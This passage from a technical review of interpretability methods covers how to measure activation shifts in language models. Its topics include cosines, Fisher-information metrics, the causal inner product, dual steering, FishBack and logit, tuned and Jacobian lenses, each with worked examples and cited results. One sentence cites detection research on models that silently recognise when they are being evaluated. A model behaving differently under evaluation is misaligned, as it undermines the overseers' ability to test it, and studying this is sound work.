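For $r = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.87, and for $r = 0.1$, as in the example, it is 0.995. With thousands of dimensions, a shift can easily have a cosine of 0.1 or less with the readout direction, so even a very high cosine between two shifts may not guarantee that their effects have the same sign. At the last layer this bound is unnecessary, because the two dot products give the effects directly.

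The cosine between two shifts equals the correlation between their effects across readout directions drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. A cosine of 0.98 therefore means that the shifts would have similar effects on most randomly chosen readouts, but it doesn't guarantee similar effects on the readout under study.

#### Different coordinates, same model

The cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate, which can be changed without affecting the output. For example, dividing the second entry of every state by 100 and multiplying the second entry of every unembedding row by 100 leaves all logits the same. But the shifts (1, 10) and (−1, 10) become (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), and their cosine changes from 0.98 to −0.98.

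*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains this by noting that shifts and readouts are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of $d$ numbers. If an invertible matrix $M$ changes the coordinates, a shift $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$, while a readout $w$ becomes $M^{-\top}w$. This preserves the dot product of a readout and a shift but generally changes the cosine between two shifts.

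Real models have some of this freedom too. Their final normalisation usually multiplies each entry by a learned constant, the gain. Many analysts move the gain into the unembedding matrix, which leaves every prediction the same. This can change the cosine between two shifts, but it doesn't affect the change in log-odds.

A trained model has one particular set of weights, and its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that anyone who draws a broader conclusion from such angles must show that they remain stable across training runs. Plain cosines often work reasonably well in practice, possibly because gradient descent favours solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues for this tendency from a simplified model of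 next-token prediction. It would make ordinary angles informative even though the training objective doesn't require them to be.

#### Cosines between label vectors

The cosine similarity between two tokens' unembedding rows does not show whether the tokens get similar probabilities. Nielsen (2026) proves this for any softmax classifier in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*. For any two labels, there is another model with identical probabilities on every input in which the cosine between the two rows is 1, and one in which it is −1.

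This is because adding the same vector to every row changes all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding $-(w_a + w_b)/2$ turns the rows for $a$ and $b$ into $(w_a - w_b)/2$ and its negative, which have a cosine of −1. Adding $w_a - 2w_b$ turns them into $2(w_a - w_b)$ and $w_a - w_b$, which have a cosine of 1.

Centring the rows so that they average zero removes this freedom. But as Nielsen notes, two labels whose rows have a low cosine can still both be likely for the same input. Take the centred rows (1, 3), (1, −3) and (−2, 0). The first two have a cosine of −0.8, yet the state (5, 0) gives each of their labels a probability of almost exactly one half. Fixing the length of the rows doesn't rule this out either.

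Cosines between differences of rows are more useful. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the labels a softmax model can produce. This makes sense because $a$ ranks above $b$ exactly when $(w_a - w_b)\cdot y$ is positive. Two models can have the same cosines between rows but differ in which rankings they can produce. In one of their examples, one of two such models can never rank the third label first. However, even the cosines between differences don't determine the probabilities for a given input.

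### What the final normalisation changes

Many studies store the last hidden state before normalisation, where the link to log-odds is no longer exact. The most common kind of normalisation in current models divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. With the gain moved into the unembedding matrix, this is

$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Now add a small shift $\eta$ to $h$. The part of $\eta$ that points along $h$ only changes its length, and the normalisation cancels that. The perpendicular part turns the vector, by an angle that is inversely proportional to the length of $h$. The normalised state therefore moves by

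$$\delta \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\left(\eta - \frac{\eta\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h\right)$$

Doubling the length of the starting state without changing its direction halves the effect of a given shift. Layer normalisation, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect.

The formula is only a first-order approximation. Suppose the state before normalisation is (0, 20) and the readout direction is again (1, 0).

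| Shift before normalisation | Length of the shifted state | Actual change in log-odds | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 30.0 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| (−1, 10) | 30.0 | −0.047 | −0.071 |
| (1, −10) | 10.0 | 0.141 | 0.071 |

The first and third shifts had the same effect when applied after the normalisation, but when applied before it, the third has three times the effect of the first because it shortens the state instead of lengthening it. For larger shifts, the part along the current state therefore affects the output, since it changes the number by which the model divides the rest of the state.

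When both prompts are available, the approximation is unnecessary. For each question, one can normalise the two states separately and subtract the results. Averaging the states across questions before normalising gives a slightly different answer, because their lengths vary from question to question. The derivative is useful when there is no second run to measure, for instance when predicting a steering vector's effect.

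### Measuring a shift by its effect on every token

After the final normalisation, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after a shift has a simple form. Let $A(y) = \ln\sum_t e^{w_t\cdot y}$ be the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. A shift $\delta$ changes the log-probability of token $t$ by $w_t\cdot\delta - A(y+\delta) + A(y)$. Averaging the negative of this over the original prediction gives

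$$D(P_y \,\|\, P_{y+\delta}) = A(y+\delta) - A(y) - \bar w\cdot\delta$$

The gradient of $A$ is $\bar w$, so the first-order terms cancel. The remaining leading term comes from the second derivative, a matrix called the Fisher information:

$$D(P_y \,\|\, P_{y+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_t p_t\,(w_t - \bar w)(w_t - \bar w)^\top$$

$F$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with each token weighted by its current probability. So $\delta^\top F\,\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes $w_t\cdot\delta$ under the same weights. If a shift raises all logits equally, this variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same, however large the shift is.

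For the three cases in the earlier probability table, the approximation gives 0.005, 0.125 and 0.045, and the true divergences are 0.007, 0.120 and 0.035. The approximation is close at a probability of 0.50 and about 30% off at the extremes. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) assumes that every token has a probability above zero so that this expansion is valid, and handles near-zero probabilities separately. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but rare tokens make the approximation less reliable.

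Replacing the ordinary dot product with $\delta_A^\top F\,\delta_B$ gives a cosine based on outputs:

$$\cos_F(\delta_A, \delta_B) = \frac{\delta_A^\top F\,\delta_B}{\sqrt{\delta_A^\top F\,\delta_A}\,\sqrt{\delta_B^\top F\,\delta_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the logit changes that the two shifts cause, with each token weighted by its current probability. It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If Yes and No hold all the probability, it is −1 for the shifts (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which change the prediction in opposite directions, and 1 for (1, 10) and (1, −10), which change it in the same direction.

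With only two possible tokens, the Fisher cosine is always 1 or −1, so it shows only whether the two effects have the same sign. It becomes more informative as the probability spreads over more tokens. It also changes with the baseline, because each question has its own prediction and therefore its own $F$. For a set of questions, one should calculate the cosine for each question instead of applying one matrix to the mean shifts. The same method works for earlier layers, but it requires the derivative of all later layers.

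### The causal inner product

An earlier alternative to plain cosine uses one matrix for all inputs. To address the problem of coordinates described above, Park and colleagues (2023) looked for an inner product, a generalised dot product, that would reflect meaning. Under this inner product, two concepts should be perpendicular if they can vary independently. A word's gender and language can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian can't, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

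To turn the principle into a formula, they assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are statistically independent. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with $d$ free parameters. They set these parameters to the simplest value, without a principle for doing so, and obtained

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,v$$

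for differences $u$ and $v$ between unembedding rows, with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally.

Activation shifts are the other kind of object, so their matching formula uses the covariance itself, $\delta_A^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,\delta_B$. This is the Fisher product for a model that assigns every token the same probability. The resulting cosine is the correlation between two shifts' logit changes over the whole vocabulary. Unlike plain cosine, it takes account of the output, but it gives thousands of tokens that would never follow the prompt as much weight as Yes and No, so the Fisher product at the model's actual probabilities is more relevant to a specific question.

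In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, though directions for related concepts, such as pairs of languages, overlapped more. Park and colleagues (2023) then used $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}$ to turn concept directions into steering vectors. The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left the log-odds of "King" over "king" about the same. A strong enough vector made "queen" the most likely continuation of "Long live the".

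The steering result on log-odds partly follows from the first result. The effect of such a steering vector on a word pair is, by the exact identity, the causal inner product between that pair's difference and the concept direction. So if the directions for gender and capitalisation are perpendicular, steering one must leave the log-odds of the other unchanged on average.

The near-perpendicularity may also be weak evidence about meaning. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step called whitening, evens out the variation of the unembedding rows. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are then nearly perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

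Exceptions to perpendicularity are better evidence than perpendicularity itself. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 language contrasts in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that whitening can make directions nearly perpendicular, so they examined the pairs that deviated. The overlaps followed known relationships between the languages, which whitening alone would not explain. Adding the directions to hidden states shifted the log-odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. The weak effect on the text is the more informative finding, because a shift in log-odds follows almost automatically at the last layer.

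### Dual steering

A common way to steer is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from the hidden state $y$, and add the probe's weight vector to the state. In Park and colleagues' (2026) notation, a probe with weights $\beta$ and offset $b$ gives the concept's probability as $\sigma(\beta\cdot y + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The weight vector is used to read a value from the hidden state, so adding it to the state mistakenly treats it as a shift in that state. This raises the probe's value but may also change much else.

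Park and colleagues (2026) propose adding the weights to the average unembedding row $\bar w$ instead, a method they call dual steering. To carry it out, one needs the hidden state whose prediction has this new average. For a small step, $\bar w$ moves by $F\,\delta$, so the required shift is the solution of

$$F\,\delta = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. After each step, one recalculates $F$ and solves again.

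The method rests on a theorem about the states where the probe has a chosen value. If one of these states gives the prediction with the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction, its average unembedding row differs from the original one by a multiple of $\beta$. This is because the divergence at a state $y$ equals $A(y) - \bar w_0\cdot y$ plus a constant, where $\bar w_0$ is the original average. Its gradient is $\bar w - \bar w_0$, where $\bar w$ is the average at $y$, and this must be parallel to $\beta$ at a minimum with $\beta\cdot y$ held fixed.

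This part of the theorem shows only that dual steering disturbs the whole prediction as little as possible for a given value of the probe. Two stronger assumptions lead to the claim that it best preserves everything except the target concept:

- The probe must give the correct probability of the concept at every possible state, including states far from its training data.
- The prediction must split neatly into the concept and everything else. For gender after "He is my", the ratio of "father" to "mother" must equal the ratio of "uncle" to "aunt", and words such as "friend" must be unaffected by the concept.

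In practice, the equation often has no solution. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, only a few rows contribute to $F$, and $\beta$ may lie outside the directions they cover. Park and colleagues (2026) therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $F$, so their algorithm follows the path in the theorem only approximately.

They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with text from the web and concepts such as changing a verb to the third person or English to French. They compared dual steering with ordinary addition at equal probabilities of the target concept. They measured side effects by the total probability of words related to the concept, the KL divergence of the rest of the prediction, and changes in its ranking. Dual steering did better overall on all three. In one example, a text about what it costs taxpayers ended with "to build and". Dual steering moved probability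 from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary addition moved much of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

Park and colleagues (2026) chose test contexts where the three most likely tokens all belonged to the concept's word pairs and together held at least 70% of the probability, which favoured a clean result. The assumption about the probe also failed. At the same probe value, states on the dual steering path usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural states did. Dual steering still did better than ordinary addition, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why.

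The gap between the methods also depended on the vector. When the vector was a difference between mean hidden states, ordinary addition often preserved the rest of the prediction well, although the ranking of other tokens could still change. Such a difference is a shift, not a readout, so adding it to a hidden state involves no mismatch. The case for dual steering is therefore stronger for probe weights than for the mean differences researchers get by comparing prompts.

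## Estimating the effect of a shift at an earlier layer

A shift at an earlier layer passes through the remaining attention and feed-forward blocks before it reaches the unembedding. Those blocks transform the shift differently depending on the prompt, so no fixed readout direction gives its effect on the log-odds. The usual estimate treats the remaining layers as linear around the model's hidden state before the shift.

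### The first-order prediction

Let $y$ again be the normalised final state at the last position. The Jacobian of the remaining layers, $J = \partial y/\partial h_\ell$, is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of the hidden state at layer $\ell$. A small shift $\delta$ moves $y$ by about $J\delta$. Putting this into the exact formula for the last layer gives the first-order prediction:

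$$\Delta \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} \approx (w_a - w_b)^\top J\,\delta$$

Suppose that hidden states have two entries and that the readout direction for Yes over No is (1, 0). One block remains, and it adds $2\max(h_2 - 1,\, 0)$ to the first entry, where $h_2$ is the second entry. We can leave out the normalisation. If $h_2$ starts at 2, raising it by 1 raises the first entry by 2, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

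Applied after the last layer, the shifts (1, 10) and (−1, 10) change the log-odds by +1 and −1. Applied one block earlier, they change the log-odds by +21 and +19. The second entry, which has no effect after the last layer, almost entirely determines the change here.

### Two ways to compute it

For hidden states with 4,096 entries, $J$ has almost 17 million entries, and computing all of them takes thousands of passes through the model. But the prediction only requires a product with $J$, and two methods can compute that product with far fewer passes.

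**One shift, all tokens.** Forward-mode automatic differentiation carries the derivative along $\delta$ through the remaining layers and returns $J\delta$. Multiplying by $W_U$ then gives the predicted logit change for every token in the vocabulary. If $f$ stands for the remaining layers, a finite difference does the same job with two partial forward passes:

$$J\delta \approx \frac{f(h_\ell + \varepsilon\delta) - f(h_\ell - \varepsilon\delta)}{2\varepsilon}$$

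In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the finite difference, with a step size of $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, because forward-mode differentiation conflicted with the optimised attention code of their larger models. In the 16-bit number formats that many models run in, rounding would mostly erase a step this small.

**One pair of tokens, all shifts.** The vector $g = J^\top(w_a - w_b)$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the hidden state. One backward pass computes it for every layer and position, and the predicted effect of any shift $\delta$ is the dot product $g\cdot\delta$. This method is better for comparing many added sentences, because each question needs only one backward pass on its baseline prompt.

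The gradient differs from question to question, so one should compute $g\cdot\delta$ for each question and average the results. Multiplying the mean gradient by the mean shift can give a different answer. For example, suppose two questions have shifts (3, 1) and (1, −1) and gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1), respectively. The predicted effect is 1 on both questions, but the mean gradient is zero, so the product of the means is also zero.

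### Adding up the positions

As noted earlier, a changed prompt also moves the hidden states at earlier positions. To first order, the contributions of all positions add up:

$$\Delta\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} \approx \sum_k g_k\cdot\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the shift at position $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the final log-odds with respect to the hidden state there.

The last position's share of this sum depends on the layer. For example, suppose one prompt contains instruction A and the other contains an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Before the first layer, the hidden states are token embeddings and both prompts end with the same token, so the shift is zero at the last position and the whole difference is in the added sentence. After the last layer, only the last position affects the next token, so its shift accounts for the whole effect. In between, attention moves the effect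 towards the last position, perhaps through the question or the chat template.

In an invented example, the shifts at some middle layer might contribute 0.9 from the added sentence, 0.3 from the question and 0.4 from the last position, for a total of 1.6. The last-position shift would then account for a quarter of the effect, so a researcher who compared only last-position shifts would miss most of it.

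Some practical points follow:

- The two prompts need equal lengths. Otherwise the added tokens have no partner, and the sum leaves out their contribution.
- Contributions can be negative, so one position's share can exceed 100%.
- Sums from different layers estimate the same total, so adding them together would count the effect several times.
- Both runs are available, so the researcher knows the actual change in log-odds and can compare the sum with it at no extra cost. If the two differ a lot, the shift is too large for a linear estimate, and the shares of single positions mean little.

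The output is much more sensitive to some positions than to others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian between each position at a given layer and each position at the final layer of Qwen3-8B. A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total, and the concentration increased with depth. Many of the large values linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The size of a Jacobian doesn't depend on the shift, though, so a position with a large Jacobian may still contribute nothing to the choice between Yes and No.

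### Lenses

The gradient is useful only if the researcher already knows which tokens to compare. To find out which tokens a shift promotes, researchers often use a lens, which replaces the remaining layers with one fixed map and then applies the model's unembedding. The three common lenses use different maps.

| Method | Map in place of the remaining layers | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
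| Logit lens | the identity | nothing to estimate |
| Tuned lens | a matrix plus a constant vector, one of each per layer | training to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | an average Jacobian, one per layer | derivatives averaged over many texts and positions |
| Forward product (no lens) | the Jacobian for this prompt | derivatives at this prompt |

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats the hidden state as if the later layers added nothing to it. This approximation is reasonable near the output, where the running sum is almost complete. In the two-entry example, the lens would predict changes of +1 and −1 instead of +21 and +19. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for the differences between layers.

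The Jacobian lens is the newest of the three. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer they computed

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,k'}}{\partial h_{\ell,k}}\right]$$

where the average runs over a thousand texts of 128 tokens, over all positions $k$, and over all positions $k'$ from $k$ onwards. Because $k'$ includes later positions, the lens also picks up words that the model might say further on. Its scores therefore aren't predictions for the next token alone.

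The scale of the scores also matters when predicting a change in log-odds. Gurnee and colleagues' published pseudocode sums the derivatives over later positions instead of averaging them, and *REVEAL* (2026) does the same to match their code. With 128 tokens, the sum is about 64 times the average. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, but it would badly distort the predicted change.

#### Fitted maps and average derivatives

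The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace a nonlinear function with a linear map. The tuned lens fits its map to predict the final state that usually accompanies a given hidden state, while the Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which describe how a small change in the hidden state would affect the final state. For example, if two entries of the hidden state always rise together and the later layers use only one of them, a fitted map may give weight to both, but the derivative with respect to the unused entry is zero.

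Yan and colleagues worked out when an average derivative equals the slope of the best linear fit. Let $\pi$ be the probability density of the hidden states, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to the density:

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla\ln\pi(h)^\top\big]$$

For a Gaussian density, $\nabla\ln\pi(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is the least-squares slope. For other densities, the average derivative and the least-squares slope generally differ. Suppose the hidden states form two separate clusters, and the output is constant within each cluster but higher in one. The average derivative is then zero, while the fitted line slopes upwards. The fitted line would better predict the effect of a shift that moves a state from one cluster to the other.

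Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that outlier entries make transformer hidden states far from Gaussian. This objection holds for models with outliers as large as those described earlier. In Yan and colleagues' own measurements on Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from the non-Gaussian distribution were both larger in earlier layers.

### Applying a lens to a difference

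Researchers designed these lenses for whole hidden states, and using them on shifts requires some changes.

Applying the tuned lens to a shift requires leaving out the lens's constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the readout of one state from that of another, so including it would add content that doesn't come from the shift. Without it, the tuned lens may have little advantage over the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity, and its advantage came almost entirely from the constant. At those depths, the two lenses would give nearly the same readout of a shift.

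The final normalisation causes a subtler problem, because its scale $r$ depends on the vector being normalised. If one feeds a shift into the full lens given in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), $r$ adjusts to the size of the shift, so a shift and a hundredth of that shift get identical readouts. The resulting probabilities are therefore meaningless, although the ranking of tokens is still usable.

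Reading both states and subtracting the scores doesn't fully solve this. Let $z_0$ and $z_A$ be a token's scores before the division, under the baseline and under instruction A. Then

$$\frac{z_A}{r_A} - \frac{z_0}{r_0} = \frac{z_A - z_0}{r_A} + \left(\frac{1}{r_A} - \frac{1}{r_0}\right) z_0$$

The last term rescales the baseline scores. If $r_A$ is 10% larger than $r_0$, they all shrink by 9%, and the highest-scoring baseline tokens seem to lose support. The model's own normalisation has a similar effect, but it uses the scale of the true final state, which the lens doesn't reproduce. It is simpler to compute $W_U \bar J_\ell\,\delta$ and divide it by the scale of the final state in the baseline run. One should look at the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest, because a shift can work by suppressing an answer.

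The Jacobian lens is in one respect better suited to activation shifts than to whole states, because a derivative describes a change. Applying it to a whole state leaves out the constant term that a linear approximation needs.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, applied the Jacobian lens to differences between hidden states, using pairs of prompts that differed in the kind of uncertainty they induced without naming it. The difference for ambiguity promoted "ambiguous" and "ambiguity", the one for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial" and "contentious", and the one for missing information promoted "cannot" and "unable". This preliminary check suggests that the lens can show what a shift is about even when the relevant words don't appear in the prompts. It doesn't measure how much the shift changes any particular answer.

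### What an average Jacobian can miss

In the two-entry example, the remaining block has no effect on small shifts if $h_2$ starts at 0 instead of 2. Suppose $h_2$ starts at 0 in half of all prompts and at 2 in the other half. A shift of (0, 0.5) then changes the log-odds by 1 in one half and by 0 in the other. The average Jacobian predicts a change of 0.5 for every prompt, which is wrong for all of them. If the block raised the log-odds in half of the prompts and lowered them equally in the rest, the average would be zero.

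Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a formula. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\|\bar J_\ell\, v\| = a(v)\,\rho_{\text{pos}}(v)\,\rho_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_{\text{pos}}$ is high if the response has the same direction at different later positions, and $\rho_{\text{ctx}}$ is high if it has the same direction in different texts. A push along $v$ can therefore have a strong effect in every prompt but an average effect close to zero if the direction of the response varies from prompt to prompt.

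To test this, they trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, and varied one factor at a time. With few exceptions, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order. The results matched the theory less closely for consistency across texts. The transformers treated the least consistent variable much more uniformly than predicted, so averaging may lose less in practice than in theory.

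Averaging probably removes the effect of instruction A, since reversing the question should reverse the effect. In ordinary text, a representation of someone's preference for working from home has no consistent connection with the word "Yes". The Jacobian lens might therefore show "home" or "remote" but not "Yes", even if the shift fully accounts for the rise in log-odds. The gradient for the actual question would show the effect. Instruction B tells the model to favour one word whatever the question, so an average map is more likely to capture its effect.

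### How well the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. In one example, the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens recovered these intermediate concepts more often than the other lenses on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two and substantial on the rest. The tuned lens tended to output the final answer early, and in the Mars example it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model.

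Another experiment tested whether the directions affect the model's computation. On multi-step reasoning problems, removing the Jacobian lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with Jacobian lens directions than with the other two.

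In another experiment, they computed a shift by taking the hidden state after "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this shift into a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions, which typically held 6% to 7% of the squared length, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same length and used each to replace a concept that the model had been asked to name. The combination brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder thus had little effect on what the model named, but a plain cosine would mostly reflect it because it makes up more than nine tenths of the shift's squared length.

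However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Through most of the network, its prediction was further from the model's than the uncorrected logit lens's was. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they want to see intermediate steps, not the output. But it also means that their results support using the lens to describe a shift, not to calculate the shift's effect on an answer. They also report that the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and that concepts without a single-token name are hard to find.

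Ostrow and colleagues mainly object that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. In four open models, the 100 largest singular values of the average, which measure how strongly it stretches its main directions, differed visibly from those of the individual matrices. Yan and colleagues, who describe their work as unfinished, criticise weighting all pairs of positions equally. When they kept only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at 22 combinations of layer and position on average, up from 19.

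The choice of words to look for can matter as much as the choice of lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the Jacobian lens can predict, at the start of a model's turn, if the model will produce a certain marker. The original readout had a median score of 0.53 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A readout that used a difference of scores based on a larger word list reached 0.72.

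### The pullback Fisher metric

Sometimes the question is how much a shift changes the prediction as a whole. At the last layer, the KL divergence caused by a small shift $\delta_y$ of the final state is about $\tfrac12\,\delta_y^\top F\,\delta_y$, where $F$ is the output Fisher matrix. A shift $\delta$ at an earlier layer moves the final state by about $J\delta$. Substituting gives

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J\delta)^\top F\,(J\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

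Wang and colleagues call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the output's measure of distance back to the earlier layer. They write $H$ for $F$.

As at the last layer, $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ is the weighted variance of the logit changes, and the cosine between two shifts under $G$ is the weighted correlation of their logit changes. One forward product per shift is therefore enough to calculate both, without computing $G$. If the prompts differ at several positions, one sums the predicted logit changes over positions before taking the variance or correlation.

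In the two-entry example, with Yes and No as the only tokens, the shifts (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a plain cosine of 0 but a cosine of 1 under $G$, because both raise the log-odds of Yes. The shift (2, −1) has size zero under $G$ because the effects of its two entries on the log-odds cancel. Like the Fisher cosine at the last layer, sizes and cosines under $G$ don't depend on the coordinates used for the hidden state, because a change of coordinates leaves $J\delta$ the same.

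The formula is accurate for small shifts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports 99 measurements on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. The shifts were deliberately small, so the result doesn't show that the formula holds for shifts as large as those caused by adding a sentence.

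### FishBack

Wang and colleagues used $G$ to design a steering method, FishBack, that changes one concept and disturbs the rest of the prediction as little as possible. Let $\beta$ be the direction of the concept at the last layer, which they took from differences between means. The concept's score then changes by $q\cdot\delta$, with $q = J^\top\beta$. Minimising $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$ while holding $q\cdot\delta$ at a chosen value $c$ leads to the condition that $G\delta$ is a multiple of $q$. The shortest solution is

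$$\delta = \frac{c}{q^\top G^{+} q}\;G^{+}q$$

where $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when $G$ has none. At the last layer, $J$ is the identity and this becomes the equation for dual steering. In the experiments, they stabilised the inverse and mixed the solution with $q$ in fixed proportions to make sure that the concept changed fast enough. They therefore tested a compromise and not the exact optimum.

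They ran FishBack on GPT-2 Small, where they could compute $G$ exactly, and on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where they used an approximation with 50 directions. The three concepts were changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran", each tested in 50 contexts, or 100 for Qwen. They steered until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability, then measured the KL divergence among all other tokens. They compared two methods only where both reached the same target in the same context. This ensures that the methods are compared at the same target probability, but it leaves out cases in which one method failed to reach the target.

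The table gives the median ratio of the other method's divergence to FishBack's. A value of 2 means the other method disturbed unrelated tokens twice as much.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five existing methods | 1.4 to 6.5 | 2.2 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| The best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
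| The same procedure without $G$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The ratio of 6.5 comes from adding the activation difference of a single pair of prompts, a method that reached only 13% of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2. Adding a mean difference, as most of the studies above do, came much closer to FishBack, with a ratio of 1.4 on GPT-2. FishBack did better in 69% of cases. This fits the finding at the last layer that mean differences often leave the rest of the prediction intact.

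At the deepest layers of the two larger models, the advantage mostly disappeared. Of 18 combinations of concept and competing method, only one showed a significant advantage at layer 24 of Llama and two at layer 27 of Qwen, compared with 10 to 18 at the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to $G$ becoming more even across directions in deep layers, which leaves less to correct. That fits Qwen, but in Llama $G$ was almost equally uneven at layers 16 and 24, and 10 of the 18 combinations still showed a significant advantage at layer 16, so something else must have contributed. The advantage did not decline in GPT-2, where all 18 combinations were significant at layer 11.

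Replacing $G$ with the output matrix $F$ at an earlier layer disturbed unrelated tokens 1.35 to 3.56 times as much as FishBack did on GPT-2 and Qwen. On Llama, too few cases reached the targets for a firm conclusion. The Fisher cosine for the last layer therefore shouldn't be applied directly to shifts from a middle layer.

Wang and colleagues also found that very few directions at a middle layer have much effect on the next token. The effective number was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 in the larger models, and between 18 and 131 out of 768 in GPT-2. The contexts were chosen by the same rule as in the tests of dual steering, which probably lowers these numbers, because a prediction concentrated on three tokens can change in only a few ways. Even so, most of a shift's length may not affect the current answer. FishBack tests steering, and it is still unknown whether the cosine under $G$ predicts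 which prompts behave alike.

### Which estimate to use

The best default for estimating a shift's effect on a specific answer is the derivative at the prompt itself. It takes about as much compute as running the model once more, and it includes effects that depend on the question. Lenses are useful for finding out what a shift is about, or when there is no particular prompt.

| Layer | Answer tokens known | Answer tokens not known |
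|---|---|---|
| After the last layer | exact dot product with the readout direction | exact logit changes for all tokens |
| Last few layers | gradient at the prompt | forward product, with the logit lens for a quick look |
| Middle layers | gradient at the prompt, summed over positions | forward product for the next token, Jacobian lens for words the model may say later |
| First third | gradient summed over positions, if the sum is close to the measured change | forward product under the same condition, and no lens |

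A researcher can compare the overall effects of two shifts by using the logit changes predicted by the forward product to compute the shifts' sizes and cosine under $G$. If the sum over positions is far from the measured change in log-odds, none of the linear estimates at that layer is reliable, and the researcher should run the model with the shifted hidden states instead.

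## Why large shifts break linear predictions

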